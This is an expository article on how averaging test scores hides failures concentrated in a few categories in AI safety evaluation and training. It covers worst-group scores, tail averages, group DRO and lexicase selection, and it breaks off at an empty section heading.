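# How Averaging over Test Cases Hides Concentrated Failures in AI Safety Training and Evaluation

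## Test cases, averages and failures that concentrate

People ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for help with almost any subject, and some of those requests are for help with something harmful. Developers therefore test each model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before they release it, and they train it on similarly large batches of scored examples. Nobody can keep thousands of results in mind, so developers usually reduce them to one number, most often an average. That average can stay high while a model fails badly on one small, recognisable kind of request.

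Developers choose between averaging over cases and looking at them separately at several stages. The first is collecting preferences, when people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer merges the judgements of many people who may disagree. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people would like them, and usually checks it by the share of comparisons it gets right overall. The developer then trains the language model to raise its average score from the reward model, sometimes under a limit on average harm. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to draw harmful responses out of the model, and the developer chooses which attacks to keep as tests. Refusal testing checks whether the model turns down harmful requests but answers harmless ones. Finally, the developer weighs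 all these results and decides whether to release the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its model Claude Fable 5.1, mentions most of these steps. It refers to paid workers who choose the responses they prefer and attack the model, refusal tests on harmful and harmless requests, and outside testers whose findings inform the launch decision.

A test case is one item on which a system receives a score, such as a prompt, a preference pair or a task. A score matrix has a row for each candidate system, a column for each test case or category of test cases, and a score in each cell. An aggregate score is one number computed from many test cases, usually the mean of their scores. Per-case scoring keeps the columns separate when a developer compares, trains or selects systems.

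### Three models, five categories

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model, P, Q and R, and can release only one. Testers send each version prompts from five categories of risky request, A to E, and record the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Q | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 68 |

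A developer who goes by the mean releases P. But P responds unsafely to 60% of the prompts in E, which is the worst result anywhere in the table, and nothing about the number 88 gives that away. A model with 88 in every column would have the same mean. Q never drops below 84 and loses by four points. (Other ways of scoring the same matrix favour Q, or give R a chance.)

P's weakness in E is a specialist failure, meaning a failure concentrated in a small set of cases while the aggregate score stays high. R is a specialist, which despite the similar name means a candidate that is best on a few cases although its average is poor. Selecting on the mean keeps P with its weakness in E and discards R, so R's strength on those few cases is lost.

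The second term has a history in genetic programming, where researchers evolve computer programs by repeatedly selecting some and mutating them. In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019) give an example in which programs must compute x₁² − x₂ on three training cases. One program, which they call a generalist, misses the right answers by 7, 12 and 8.5, for a total error of 27.5. The other misses by 103 on the first case, crashes on the second for a penalty of 1,000,000, and comes within 0.01 on the third, for a total error of 1,000,103.01. Anyone ranking by total error would discard the second program, even though only it gets any case nearly right and it may have found something useful about the problem. Similarly, nobody would choose R for release with its mean of 68, but it is the only version that handles E without a failure, and a developer trying to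 repair P would probably want to know how.

### How much each category counts

Each mean in the table is a category-averaged mean, or macro average. It is the average of the five category scores, so every category gets a fifth of the weight. Pooling all the prompts and computing one percentage would instead weight each category by its number of prompts.

Suppose categories A to D have 100 prompts each and E has 10. P gives safe responses to all 400 prompts in the first four categories and to 4 of the 10 in E, so its pooled score is 404/410, or 98.5%. Q stays at 84%, since it scores the same in every category, and R falls to 250/410, or 61%. P's lead over Q grows from 4 points to more than 14, although P's safe response rate on E is still 40%.

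Giving E more weight can reverse the effect. If w is E's share of the total weight, then P scores 100 − 60w, Q scores 84 and R scores 60 + 40w. P ranks first when w is below about 27%, Q ranks first from there up to 60%, and R ranks first above that. With 100 prompts in each of the other categories, writing about 150 prompts for E would put Q first, while writing 10 would put P first by a wide margin. Test authors often choose these numbers based on how easy the prompts are to collect, which has little to do with how much people care about E.

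Category sizes can be this uneven in practice. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, sorts the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark into broad categories. "Harm and misuse" contains 103 requests and "privacy and property" contains one. That one request carries less than 1% of the weight in a pooled score, but as much weight as the other 103 together in a category-averaged score. The category average hardly seems better, because a single request is very weak evidence about a whole category. Averaging by category keeps the large categories from dominating the total, but it also adds noise from the small ones.

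An average over categories can also differ from the score in every category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports F1 scores for classifiers, programs that flag harmful text, across seven categories. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is harmful. The best classifier in the comparison, Llama Guard 3 8B, averaged 0.556. It scored between 0.51 and 0.78 in four categories and between 0.38 and 0.42 in the other three. It was decent in some categories, such as physical harm, and poor in others, but a reader who saw only the average would think it was mediocre throughout. Much smaller classifiers were weak in the same three categories, which suggests that the weakness has more to do with how the test defines those categories than with model size.

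### Uneven scores in published tests

P, Q and R are invented. Some real models are like Q, roughly as safe in one area as in the next, but others are more uneven. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests whether models that read both images and text notice the hidden dangers in a request. Closed models from Google and OpenAI had fairly balanced results across its categories, while Google's open model Gemma-3-12B beat several closed models on sexual content but struggled with privacy violations. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a safety benchmark in Chinese, found that under adversarial rewording the ranking of the models changed from one risk category to another, which makes a single overall ranking misleading.

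The Anthropic report has a more instructive case, because the overall rate hardly changed. Testers sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of this 1.67-point gap to one area, illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. The table of results gives only the overall rate. If the 16 areas had equally many prompts, and illegal substances accounted for just over half of the gap, the harmless rate in that area would have been about 13 points lower than the older model's.

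Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately strict, so many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use, and that the app's instructions raised the overall rate to 99.53%. Even so, only the results for the separate areas showed that the model had one main problem rather than a slight general decline, and the two need different fixes.

How testers divide the cases also matters. On suicide and self-harm, the same model without added instructions responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single risky prompts. In longer conversations, where a simulated user develops the topic over many turns, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%, with a margin of error of 14 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different grading schemes and a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. But a score matrix with one "self-harm" column, filled from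 single prompts, would not have shown the problem in longer conversations.

### When a mean is the right summary

None of this makes the mean a bad statistic. It answers a particular question, and sometimes that is the question the developer has.

Suppose a share p of real requests falls in some category, the model fails on a fraction f of them, and each failure does harm of size c. The expected harm per request is the sum of p × f × c over all categories. If c is about the same in every category, and the test prompts come in the same proportions as real requests, this sum is c times the pooled failure rate. Ranking models by pooled failure rate is then the same as ranking them by expected harm, and breaking the results down by category doesn't help in choosing between them. Many ordinary defects fit this description fairly well. For example, pointless disclaimers are all about equally annoying,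 so it makes sense to ship the model that adds the fewest.

Safety tests tend to break both conditions. To begin with, failures usually differ in how much harm they do. If the five categories are equally common in use, Q does less expected harm than P, despite its lower mean, once a failure in E is about one and a half times as bad as a failure in A to D. That is a small difference in severity for safety testing, where one category may cover rude language and another help with weapons. A developer could weight each failure by its severity and keep averaging, but someone would then have to decide how many safe answers about rude language make up for one usable set of weapon instructions. For the worst harms, many people would reject that question, and if no number of successes can offset a failure, an average that lets them do so is the wrong summary.

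The second condition is that the test cases resemble real use. Developers often break this condition on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a main set of safety tests built from real conversations that earlier models had handled less than ideally, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The average over such a set is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't estimate how often models fail in real use.

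People choose what to ask, which is a problem even for a test that copies today's traffic perfectly. E made up only 10 of the 410 prompts in the pooled example, about 2.4%, but it makes up all the prompts of a user who wants what E covers. P fails on 60% of these prompts, and the user can try again. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one unsafe response in three attempts would be 94% for P, 41% for Q and zero for R. P's pooled score of 98.5% is close to irrelevant for such a user. If one unsafe response is enough to do serious damage, it also matters little how rare these users are.

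A good argument against splitting results into categories is that each category has fewer cases, which makes its score noisier. P's 40% in E is based on 4 safe responses out of 10, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 17% to 69%. With enough categories, some will look terrible by chance. Averaging across categories removes this noise, but it also removes the information about each category, so it is more reasonable to write more prompts for the categories that matter before trusting their scores.

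### Reporting results case by case

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article published in *Science* in April 2023, argued for publishing more than averages. Its opening example was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that the system misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Burnell and colleagues pointed out that the same system would score higher if it were retested only on light-skinned faces. They also described an AI system that screened for breast cancer better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had caught.

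Burnell and colleagues also objected that a simple average gives every task equal weight without anyone examining whether it should. On the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, understanding sports counted for as much as causal reasoning. Outsiders usually couldn't recalculate the averages because researchers didn't share the underlying results. Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, and blamed the poor reporting on competition for leaderboard places and conferences' tight page limits.

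In their guidelines, they asked researchers to break results down by the features likely to affect performance, to explain how they aggregate results, and to design benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They also asked researchers to release every system's result on every test item, with enough information about the items for others to run their own analyses. They acknowledged that labelling items is laborious, that small subsets of the data can produce spurious findings, and that the effort should depend on how bad a failure would be.

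Anthropic and OpenAI now report separate scores for areas such as self-harm, not just one overall number. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes much the same complaint three years on, that every benchmark run produces results on individual items and evaluators routinely discard them after computing the aggregate. The same researchers have started an archive with more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. A second archive, described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), covers over 22,000 models, but contributors don't have to include individual results, and most of what people report elsewhere is still a table of aggregates. Contributors to this second archive often leave out even the number of samples behind a score's margin of error. Averaged over the archive's 31 reporting formats, only 30% of records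 include that number. A reader who has only category scores cannot work out the pooled score without the number of prompts in each category.

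## Choosing a summary score: mean, worst group and worst tail

A developer who has kept every result still has to choose between P, Q and R, which usually means reducing each row of the score matrix to one number. That number doesn't have to be the mean. A worst-group score is the model's score in the category where it does worst, and a tail average is the mean over some worst fraction of the cases. The mean, the worst-group score and the tail average are all special cases of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which judges a model by its average under the least favourable weighting of the cases, within limits that the developer sets.

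### The formulas

Let s₁, …, sₘ be a model's scores in m categories, and let p₁, …, pₘ be the normal weights of those categories, which add up to 1. In a category average, each pᵢ is 1/m. Then:

- mean = p₁s₁ + … + pₘsₘ
- worst-group score = the smallest of s₁, …, sₘ
- tail average at α = the mean of the lowest scores that together make up a share α of the normal weight

With five equally weighted categories, the tail average at α = 0.4 is the mean of the two lowest scores. At α = 0.5, it also includes the third-lowest score at half weight. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Some papers label it by the share left out, so a CVaR "at 95%" averages over the worst 5%.

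DRO comes from the study of decisions under uncertainty. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, give the example of a business deciding how much stock to hold. Its records contain few periods of very high demand, but running out during one of them is extremely costly. DRO therefore prepares for the worst distribution of demand within some set U of distributions. It picks the decision θ that achieves

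min over θ of ( max over q in U of E_q[loss(θ)] )

where E_q is the average when cases occur with probabilities q. For the score matrix, the loss is 100 minus the score and q is a set of weights on the categories. The developer picks the model with the highest value of

min over q in U of (q₁s₁ + … + qₘsₘ).

The summary score is the lowest average an opponent could get for one model's row by choosing weights from U. If U contains only the normal weights, the opponent has no choice and the result is the mean. If U contains every set of weights that add up to 1, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the worst-group score.

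### Why a cap on the weights gives the tail average

Now suppose that the opponent may raise a case's weight to at most 1/α times its normal weight, so qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α. The opponent's best plan is to raise the lowest-scoring case to its cap, then the next lowest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Since each of these cases gets 1/α times its normal weight, the weights reach 1 exactly when the cases have a combined normal weight of α. The weighted average is then the plain mean over the worst fraction α. No other choice of weights gives a lower average, because whenever a lower-scoring case is still below its cap, moving weight to it from a higher-scoring case lowers the average.

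For five categories and α = 0.4, the cap is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the opponent puts half the weight on each of the two lowest scores.

Training programs often use a different formula for the same number. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) credits it to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

tail average of the loss = min over ζ of ( ζ + (1/α) × E[max(loss − ζ, 0)] )

P's losses are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60. At α = 0.4 the best ζ is 0, and the formula gives a tail loss of (1/0.4) × 12 = 30, which corresponds to a tail score of 70. With this formula, a program can adjust ζ and the model together without sorting the cases.

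Estimating the tail from small batches of training data introduces a bias. If each batch has one example, the "worst 5%" of the batch is that example, and averaging over batches gives the ordinary mean. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved bounds on this bias for convex losses (roughly, losses whose graph is a single bowl) and designed methods whose computation doesn't grow with the size of the training set. On two image datasets, these methods were 9 to 36 times as efficient as methods that use all the data at each step.

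### Applying the rules to P, Q and R

| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst category (α = 0.2) | 40 | 84 | 60 | Q |
| Worst two (α = 0.4) | 70 | 84 | 60 | Q |
| Worst three (α = 0.6) | 80 | 84 | 60 | Q |
| Worst four (α = 0.8) | 85 | 84 | 60 | P |
| All five, i.e. the mean | 88 | 84 | 68 | P |

So the winner depends on α. When α is at least 0.2, P's tail average is 100 − 12/α, which exceeds Q's 84 only when α is above 0.75. This matches the earlier threshold of about 27% for E's weight, because the cap lets that weight rise to 0.2/α, which is 0.267 at α = 0.75. Choosing α therefore means choosing how much one bad category may count. The data don't determine the right choice, and a developer who picks α after seeing the table can more or less pick the winner.

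R never ranks first. It would with a fixed weight of more than 60% on E, but the opponent chooses weights separately for each model and has no reason to put extra weight on the category where R does best. R's perfect score in E has no effect until α exceeds 0.8. The worst-group score and the tail average reveal P's weakness, but like the mean, they don't select R, the specialist.

With pass/fail results, the tail average over single prompts ranks models exactly as the pooled mean does, except that all models whose failure rate is at least α tie at zero, where α is the fraction of prompts in the tail. If a model fails on a share f of prompts, the tail is filled with failures first, so its failure rate is f/α, or 100% once f exceeds α. For a given α, this depends only on f. In the earlier example with 410 prompts, averaging over the worst 5% gives P a score of 71 and both Q and R a score of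 zero. To learn anything new from the tail, the developer has to group the prompts first or grade how bad each failure is.

### Training for the worst group

The same choice comes up in training, which adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss that is high on examples the model handles badly. Ordinary training lowers the mean loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead lowered the loss of the worst group, using data in which every example carried a group label. This method is called group DRO. They preferred named groups to a broader set of reweightings because a broad set can include mixtures of data that will never occur, which makes training too pessimistic.

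The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Compute the current loss of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, and go back to step 2.

Sagawa and colleagues used a faster version that picks one group at random in each round, draws an example from it, updates only that group's weight, and then renormalizes the weights.

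P has a loss of 0 in categories A to D and 0.6 in E. With η set to 1, E's weight starts at 0.20, rises to 0.31 after one round and 0.45 after two, and would reach 0.83 after five if P stayed the same. But P is learning from E meanwhile, and if its loss in E falls below its loss in another category, that category begins to gain weight instead.

An earlier algorithm switched fully to the worst group in every round, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that, when the loss is convex, their gradual version approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the case for using the method there is empirical. The gradual version added less than 5% to the running time.

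A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, perhaps by sampling every group equally often. With convex losses, some fixed set of weights leads to the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. For example, if Q scored 70 in every category instead of 84, either P or R would score at least 76 whatever fixed weight E got, so no fixed weighting would pick Q. Q would still have the best worst-group score, at 70 against 60 for R and 40 for P.

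### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks, each with a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but has no bearing on it. In Waterbirds, they pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land backgrounds. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the model had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually signalled a contradiction, and only 1,521 of 206,175 examples contained such a word in a pair where one sentence did follow from the other.

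With the usual settings, ordinary training reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracies of only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only slightly on MultiNLI, to 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues described this as no improvement, although Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%.

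This is because both kinds of training had fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the rare groups. When every group's training loss is close to zero, no group stands out as the worst to be given more weight. The models had memorized the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to ignore the background.

Stronger regularization, which means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, made the difference. Sagawa and colleagues used a much larger penalty on the size of the parameters, or stopped training early. The model could then no longer fit every training example, and the training objective determined which ones it got wrong. On CelebA with the larger penalty, ordinary training got only 40.4% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 93.4%. Worst-group test accuracies were similar, at 37.8% and 86.7%. Without group DRO, stronger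 regularization reduced accuracy on the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, it lowered the worst-group test accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%.

They also compared the methods after tuning each one for worst-group accuracy:

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
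| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

These are gains of roughly 10 to 40 points over ordinary training, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the image tasks but none on MultiNLI, where it seemed to fit the rarest group better and the others worse.

In most later comparisons, group DRO has helped, though by widely varying amounts. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for six image and text benchmarks. Group DRO beat ordinary training on the worst group in all six, by between 3 and 42 points. The benchmark closest to safety work is CivilComments, where a classifier must recognise toxic online comments. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on it from 63.7% to 70.6%, but average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.8%. Simply resampling the data raised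 worst-group accuracy further, to 73.3%. Researchers have since applied group DRO to preference data and reward models, but the basic evidence comes from classifiers like these.

### A reproduction with very few rare cases

A group of 1,387 examples is still large, though small relative to CelebA. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO and four other methods under harsher conditions on nine image datasets. In eight of them, each rare group had only 8 training images and 2 validation images (used for choosing settings).

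Given correct group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on eight of the nine datasets. On one set of tissue scans, it rose from 9.2% to 53.9%. On hair colour, where the training data included eight blond men, it rose only from 40.6% to 43.0%, far below the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues had reached on the same kind of task. Delzer and Bender had fewer examples, but they also used a smaller network without pretraining and applied group DRO to classifiers that had already learned the shortcut. They suspected that starting from such classifiers mattered, because these often had almost no training loss left to correct, the same problem reported in 2019.

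Choosing settings was just as hard. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad model can easily score 100% by luck. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this on Waterbirds by building a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and they warned that tuning would be noisier without one. Most developers looking for a rare failure won't have a balanced set.

The method that ranked first most often in the 2026 study creates new examples instead of reweighting old ones. It edits an image until the classifier's answer flips, uses a teacher model to check whether the true class has changed, and adds the image to the training data if it hasn't. The comparison may be somewhat biased in the method's favor, because Bender helped to develop it and the teacher in the experiments was trained on balanced data. Still, if a training set has only eight examples of some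 kind, reweighting them doesn't give the classifier any new ones to learn from.

### Weak subsets inside a group

A worst-group score is a mean over the prompts in one group, so it can hide failures concentrated within that group. Q gives safe responses to 84 of every 100 prompts in category E. The worst-group score would be 84 whether the 16 failures were spread across languages or made up every prompt in a single language.

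Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested how much this matters. They changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training data never wore glasses and the blond men in the test data always did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%. Its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, so someone checking only the average would have missed the failure.

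Their remedy also trains against a worst case within each group. The program shifts the network's internal representation of each training example a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on the shifted version. It allows larger shifts for smaller groups, since a few examples are a poor guide to the rest of their group. This method reached 72.1% on the altered CelebA data, a clear improvement but 18 points below its result on the original data.

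Splitting the groups further, the more obvious fix, quickly leaves too few test cases in each group. Five risk categories in seven languages make 35 groups, and separating single prompts from long conversations makes 70.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Group DRO can't give weight to a group that is missing from the data. Park and colleagues removed one group from the training data of ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 73.1% on a version that had every group and a milder shortcut.

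More often the cases are there but nobody has labelled them. Approximate labels can be enough. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and the same kind of regularization.

Other researchers infer the groups, for example by training a model once and treating the examples it gets wrong as a hidden group. This works well on the standard benchmarks. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, four methods that don't use group labels reached worst-group accuracies between 84% and 89% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.6% for group DRO with true labels and 62.6% for ordinary training.

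These benchmarks are fairly easy for such methods, though, because they have plenty of data and a shortcut that researchers already know about. Delzer and Bender tried to infer groups by clustering maps of which parts of each image had influenced the classifier. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In some cases the clusters reflected a black bar across the image, or the background colour, instead of the intended shortcut. On one set of tissue scans, worst-group accuracy was 42.1% with no correction, 38.6% using group DRO with the inferred labels, and 75.6% using group DRO with the true labels.

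The tail average gives some protection without any labels. For any group that makes up at least a share α of the cases, spreading all the weight evenly over the group multiplies each member's weight by at most 1/α, which the opponent was already allowed to do. The group's average loss therefore can't be higher than the tail average, even if nobody has identified the group. For a smaller group with share p, the limit is α/p times the tail average. For example, P's failure rate is 29% over the worst 5% of the 410 prompts but 60% on E, which contains only 2.4% of the prompts.

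This is a good reason to set α no higher than the share of the smallest group that would matter. But it applies only to the cases the developer used to compute the tail average, so a model that has memorized its training set will have a low tail average on that set and still fail on new cases.

### Mislabelled and impossible cases

A small α makes the score more sensitive to grading errors. If graders wrongly mark 2% of safe responses as unsafe, the worst 2% of a nearly perfect model's results will consist almost entirely of grading errors. As the model improves, these errors make up more of the tail, and training on the tail then pushes the model towards the graders' mistakes. The same errors affect the mean, but each has only the same small weight as any other result.

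Waterbirds has this problem because it labels three landbird species as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Since the correction changed both the training and test data, the increase could come from better training, more accurate test labels or both. The errors had also distorted a comparison with a harder version they had made, where the waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Group DRO appeared to do slightly better on the harder version (91.7%) than on the original (90.6%). With the labels corrected, it did better on the original, as expected.

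Cases that no model can get right cause a similar problem. Suppose the prompts in E are so ambiguous that graders mark half of all responses as unsafe whatever the model does. Group DRO keeps moving weight to E even though training can't raise the score there, and the model's score in every other category could fall from 100 to 51 without changing its worst-group score.

Regularization should help a little, because a model that can't memorize single examples can't memorize wrong labels. But it doesn't remove the weight on a group whose loss won't fall. A more direct fix is to read the cases with the highest losses and correct or remove the bad ones, which is feasible because a small tail contains few cases.

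### Losses elsewhere that a minimum ignores

The worst-group score depends only on the lowest category score, even when all the labels are right. A fourth model, S, might score 99 in categories A to D and 83 in E. Very few people would choose Q over S, since S is 15 points better in four of the five categories and only one point worse in the fifth, but Q has the higher worst-group score, 84 to 83.

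Training runs show milder versions of this. Sagawa and colleagues added a bonus to the loss of small groups so that training would put more weight on them. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When the bonus was too large, the model did better on waterbirds on land but worse on the larger groups. On one of Delzer and Bender's artificial datasets, group DRO's gains for rare groups also came with lower accuracy for the common ones.

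The natural compromise is to mix the two objectives, giving a share of 1 − ε to the mean and ε to the tail average. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that this mixture is itself a DRO problem, in which the opponent must leave each case at least 1 − ε times its normal weight and can move only the rest. Every category therefore still counts toward the score, unlike in the worst-group comparison of S with Q, where A to D drop out.

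Suppose the summary score gives weight ε to the worst-group score and the rest to the mean. S then beats Q unless ε is above 0.92, so a developer would reject S only if they cared about almost nothing besides the worst category. P's score is 88 − 48ε, which falls below Q's once ε exceeds about 0.08, where E's total weight again reaches 27%. A fairly small extra weight on the worst category is therefore enough to reject P.

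This makes the mixture attractive for comparing finished models, but in training it has the same problem as group DRO. When a network fits every group in its training data almost perfectly, the mean loss, the worst-group loss and any mixture of them are all close to zero, so the choice of objective makes little difference unless something keeps the network from memorizing the data.

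## Choosing candidates one case at a time: lexicase selection

Lexicase selection compares candidates on one test case at a time, whereas the worst-group score, the tail average and their mixtures with the mean first reduce each candidate's row of the score matrix to one number. It keeps only the candidates that score best on one case, and uses another case only if several are still tied. Researchers developed it to choose which candidates a search should build on next, not to choose a model to release.

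### Why a search might keep bad programs

In each generation, genetic programming runs every program in a population on a set of training cases, chooses some programs as parents, and mutates or recombines them to make the next generation. The traditional selection method, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and chooses the one with the lowest total error as a parent.

Lee Spector proposed lexicase selection in 2012 for problems in which one program has to do several different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) repeats his example of a calculator that must add, subtract and multiply. Evolution is very unlikely to produce all three operations at once. It could produce them one at a time, but a program that adds perfectly and gets everything else wrong has a high total error, so tournament selection tends to eliminate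 it, along with its code for addition.

*Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2014) extended the argument to a broader class of problems. A problem is uncompromising if a solution must do as well on every test case as any program could. Formally, if p(t) is the error of program p on test case t, then p counts as a solution only when p(t) ≤ p′(t) for every test case t and every possible program p′. Most ordinary programming is like this, because a program that fails some of its tests isn't finished. The paper contrasts this with designing a wind turbine controller, where some compromise is unavoidable because the best settings for low wind may be poor for high wind. A rule that a model must never give usable weapon instructions is roughly uncompromising in this sense, while balancing refusing too much against refusing too little is more like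 the turbine problem.

### The algorithm

To choose one parent:

1. Put every candidate in a pool and shuffle the test cases into a random order.
2. Take the first case and find the best score on it within the pool.
3. Discard every candidate that scored worse than that.
4. If only one candidate is left, make it the parent. If several are left but the cases have run out, pick one of them at random.
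5. Otherwise, take the next case and repeat from step 3, using the best score on that case among the candidates still in the pool.

The system reshuffles the cases for every parent, so each case comes first equally often. The survey works through a small example with five programs and four cases, in which lower errors are better:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean error | Chance of selection |
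|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 | 25% |

If case 1 comes first, program 5 drops out and the other four stay. If case 2 comes next, program 3 wins. Program 5 has the worst mean error by far, but it wins whenever case 4 comes first. Program 4 ties for the best mean but never becomes a parent. It is best only on case 1, where it ties with three other programs. On each remaining case, at least one of those three beats it.

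### Drawing from P, Q and R

With the five risk categories as test cases, P, Q and R never tie, so every draw ends after one category. P wins with a score of 100 if A, B, C or D comes first, and R wins if E does. Lexicase selection therefore picks P in 80% of draws, R in 20%, and Q never.

Q is on the Pareto front, which means that no other candidate is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. But lexicase selects only from the edges of the front, and it can't select Q because Q isn't the best in any category. Selecting by worst-group score did pick Q.

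If S, the model with 99 in categories A to D and 83 in E, is added to the other three, strict lexicase selection never picks it either, because P beats it by a single point in four categories and R beats it in the fifth. Yet S has the highest mean of the four, 95.8, and is probably the model that most developers would want to release.

P's 80% is therefore the share of categories in which P leads, not a measure of how safe P is. It would be the same if P scored 0 in E instead of 40. The draws are useful because they keep R in the search. One parent in five is R, so the search has many chances to combine R's handling of E with P's handling of everything else. R doesn't have to be a good model for this to work, because nobody will deploy it.

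### Allowing near-ties

Exact ties are common when each case is a pass or a fail, but rare with continuous scores. When ties are rare, the first case usually decides which candidate is selected, and a difference of 0.1 counts as much as a difference of 50. Epsilon-lexicase selection changes step 3 to keep every candidate whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best.

If ε is 16 points, Q wins whatever order the categories are drawn in. When A comes first, P (100) and Q (84) survive and R drops out. Both also survive B, C and D, but E eliminates P. When E comes first, R (100) and Q (84) survive, and the next category eliminates R.

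This result depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance (points) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 16 to just under 24 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 24 to just under 40 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

So ε, like α in the tail average, can decide the winner, and the usual remedy is to calculate it from the data. For each case c, with e_c as the list of all the candidates' errors on that case,

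ε_c = median( |e_c − median(e_c)| ).

In category A the median score is 84 and the distances from it are 16, 0 and 24, so ε is 16. In E the distances are 44, 0 and 16, so ε is also 16. A system that calculates ε once per generation would therefore pick Q every time. Another common version recalculates ε after each elimination, using only the candidates still in the pool. Once only P and Q are left, their median in B is 92 and ε falls to 8, which eliminates Q. This version picks P in 60% of draws and Q in 40%. Geiger and colleagues report in the survey that the versions perform about equally well in practice. That is plausible for populations of hundreds, but with only three candidates the difference matters.

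### Do specialists drive the search?

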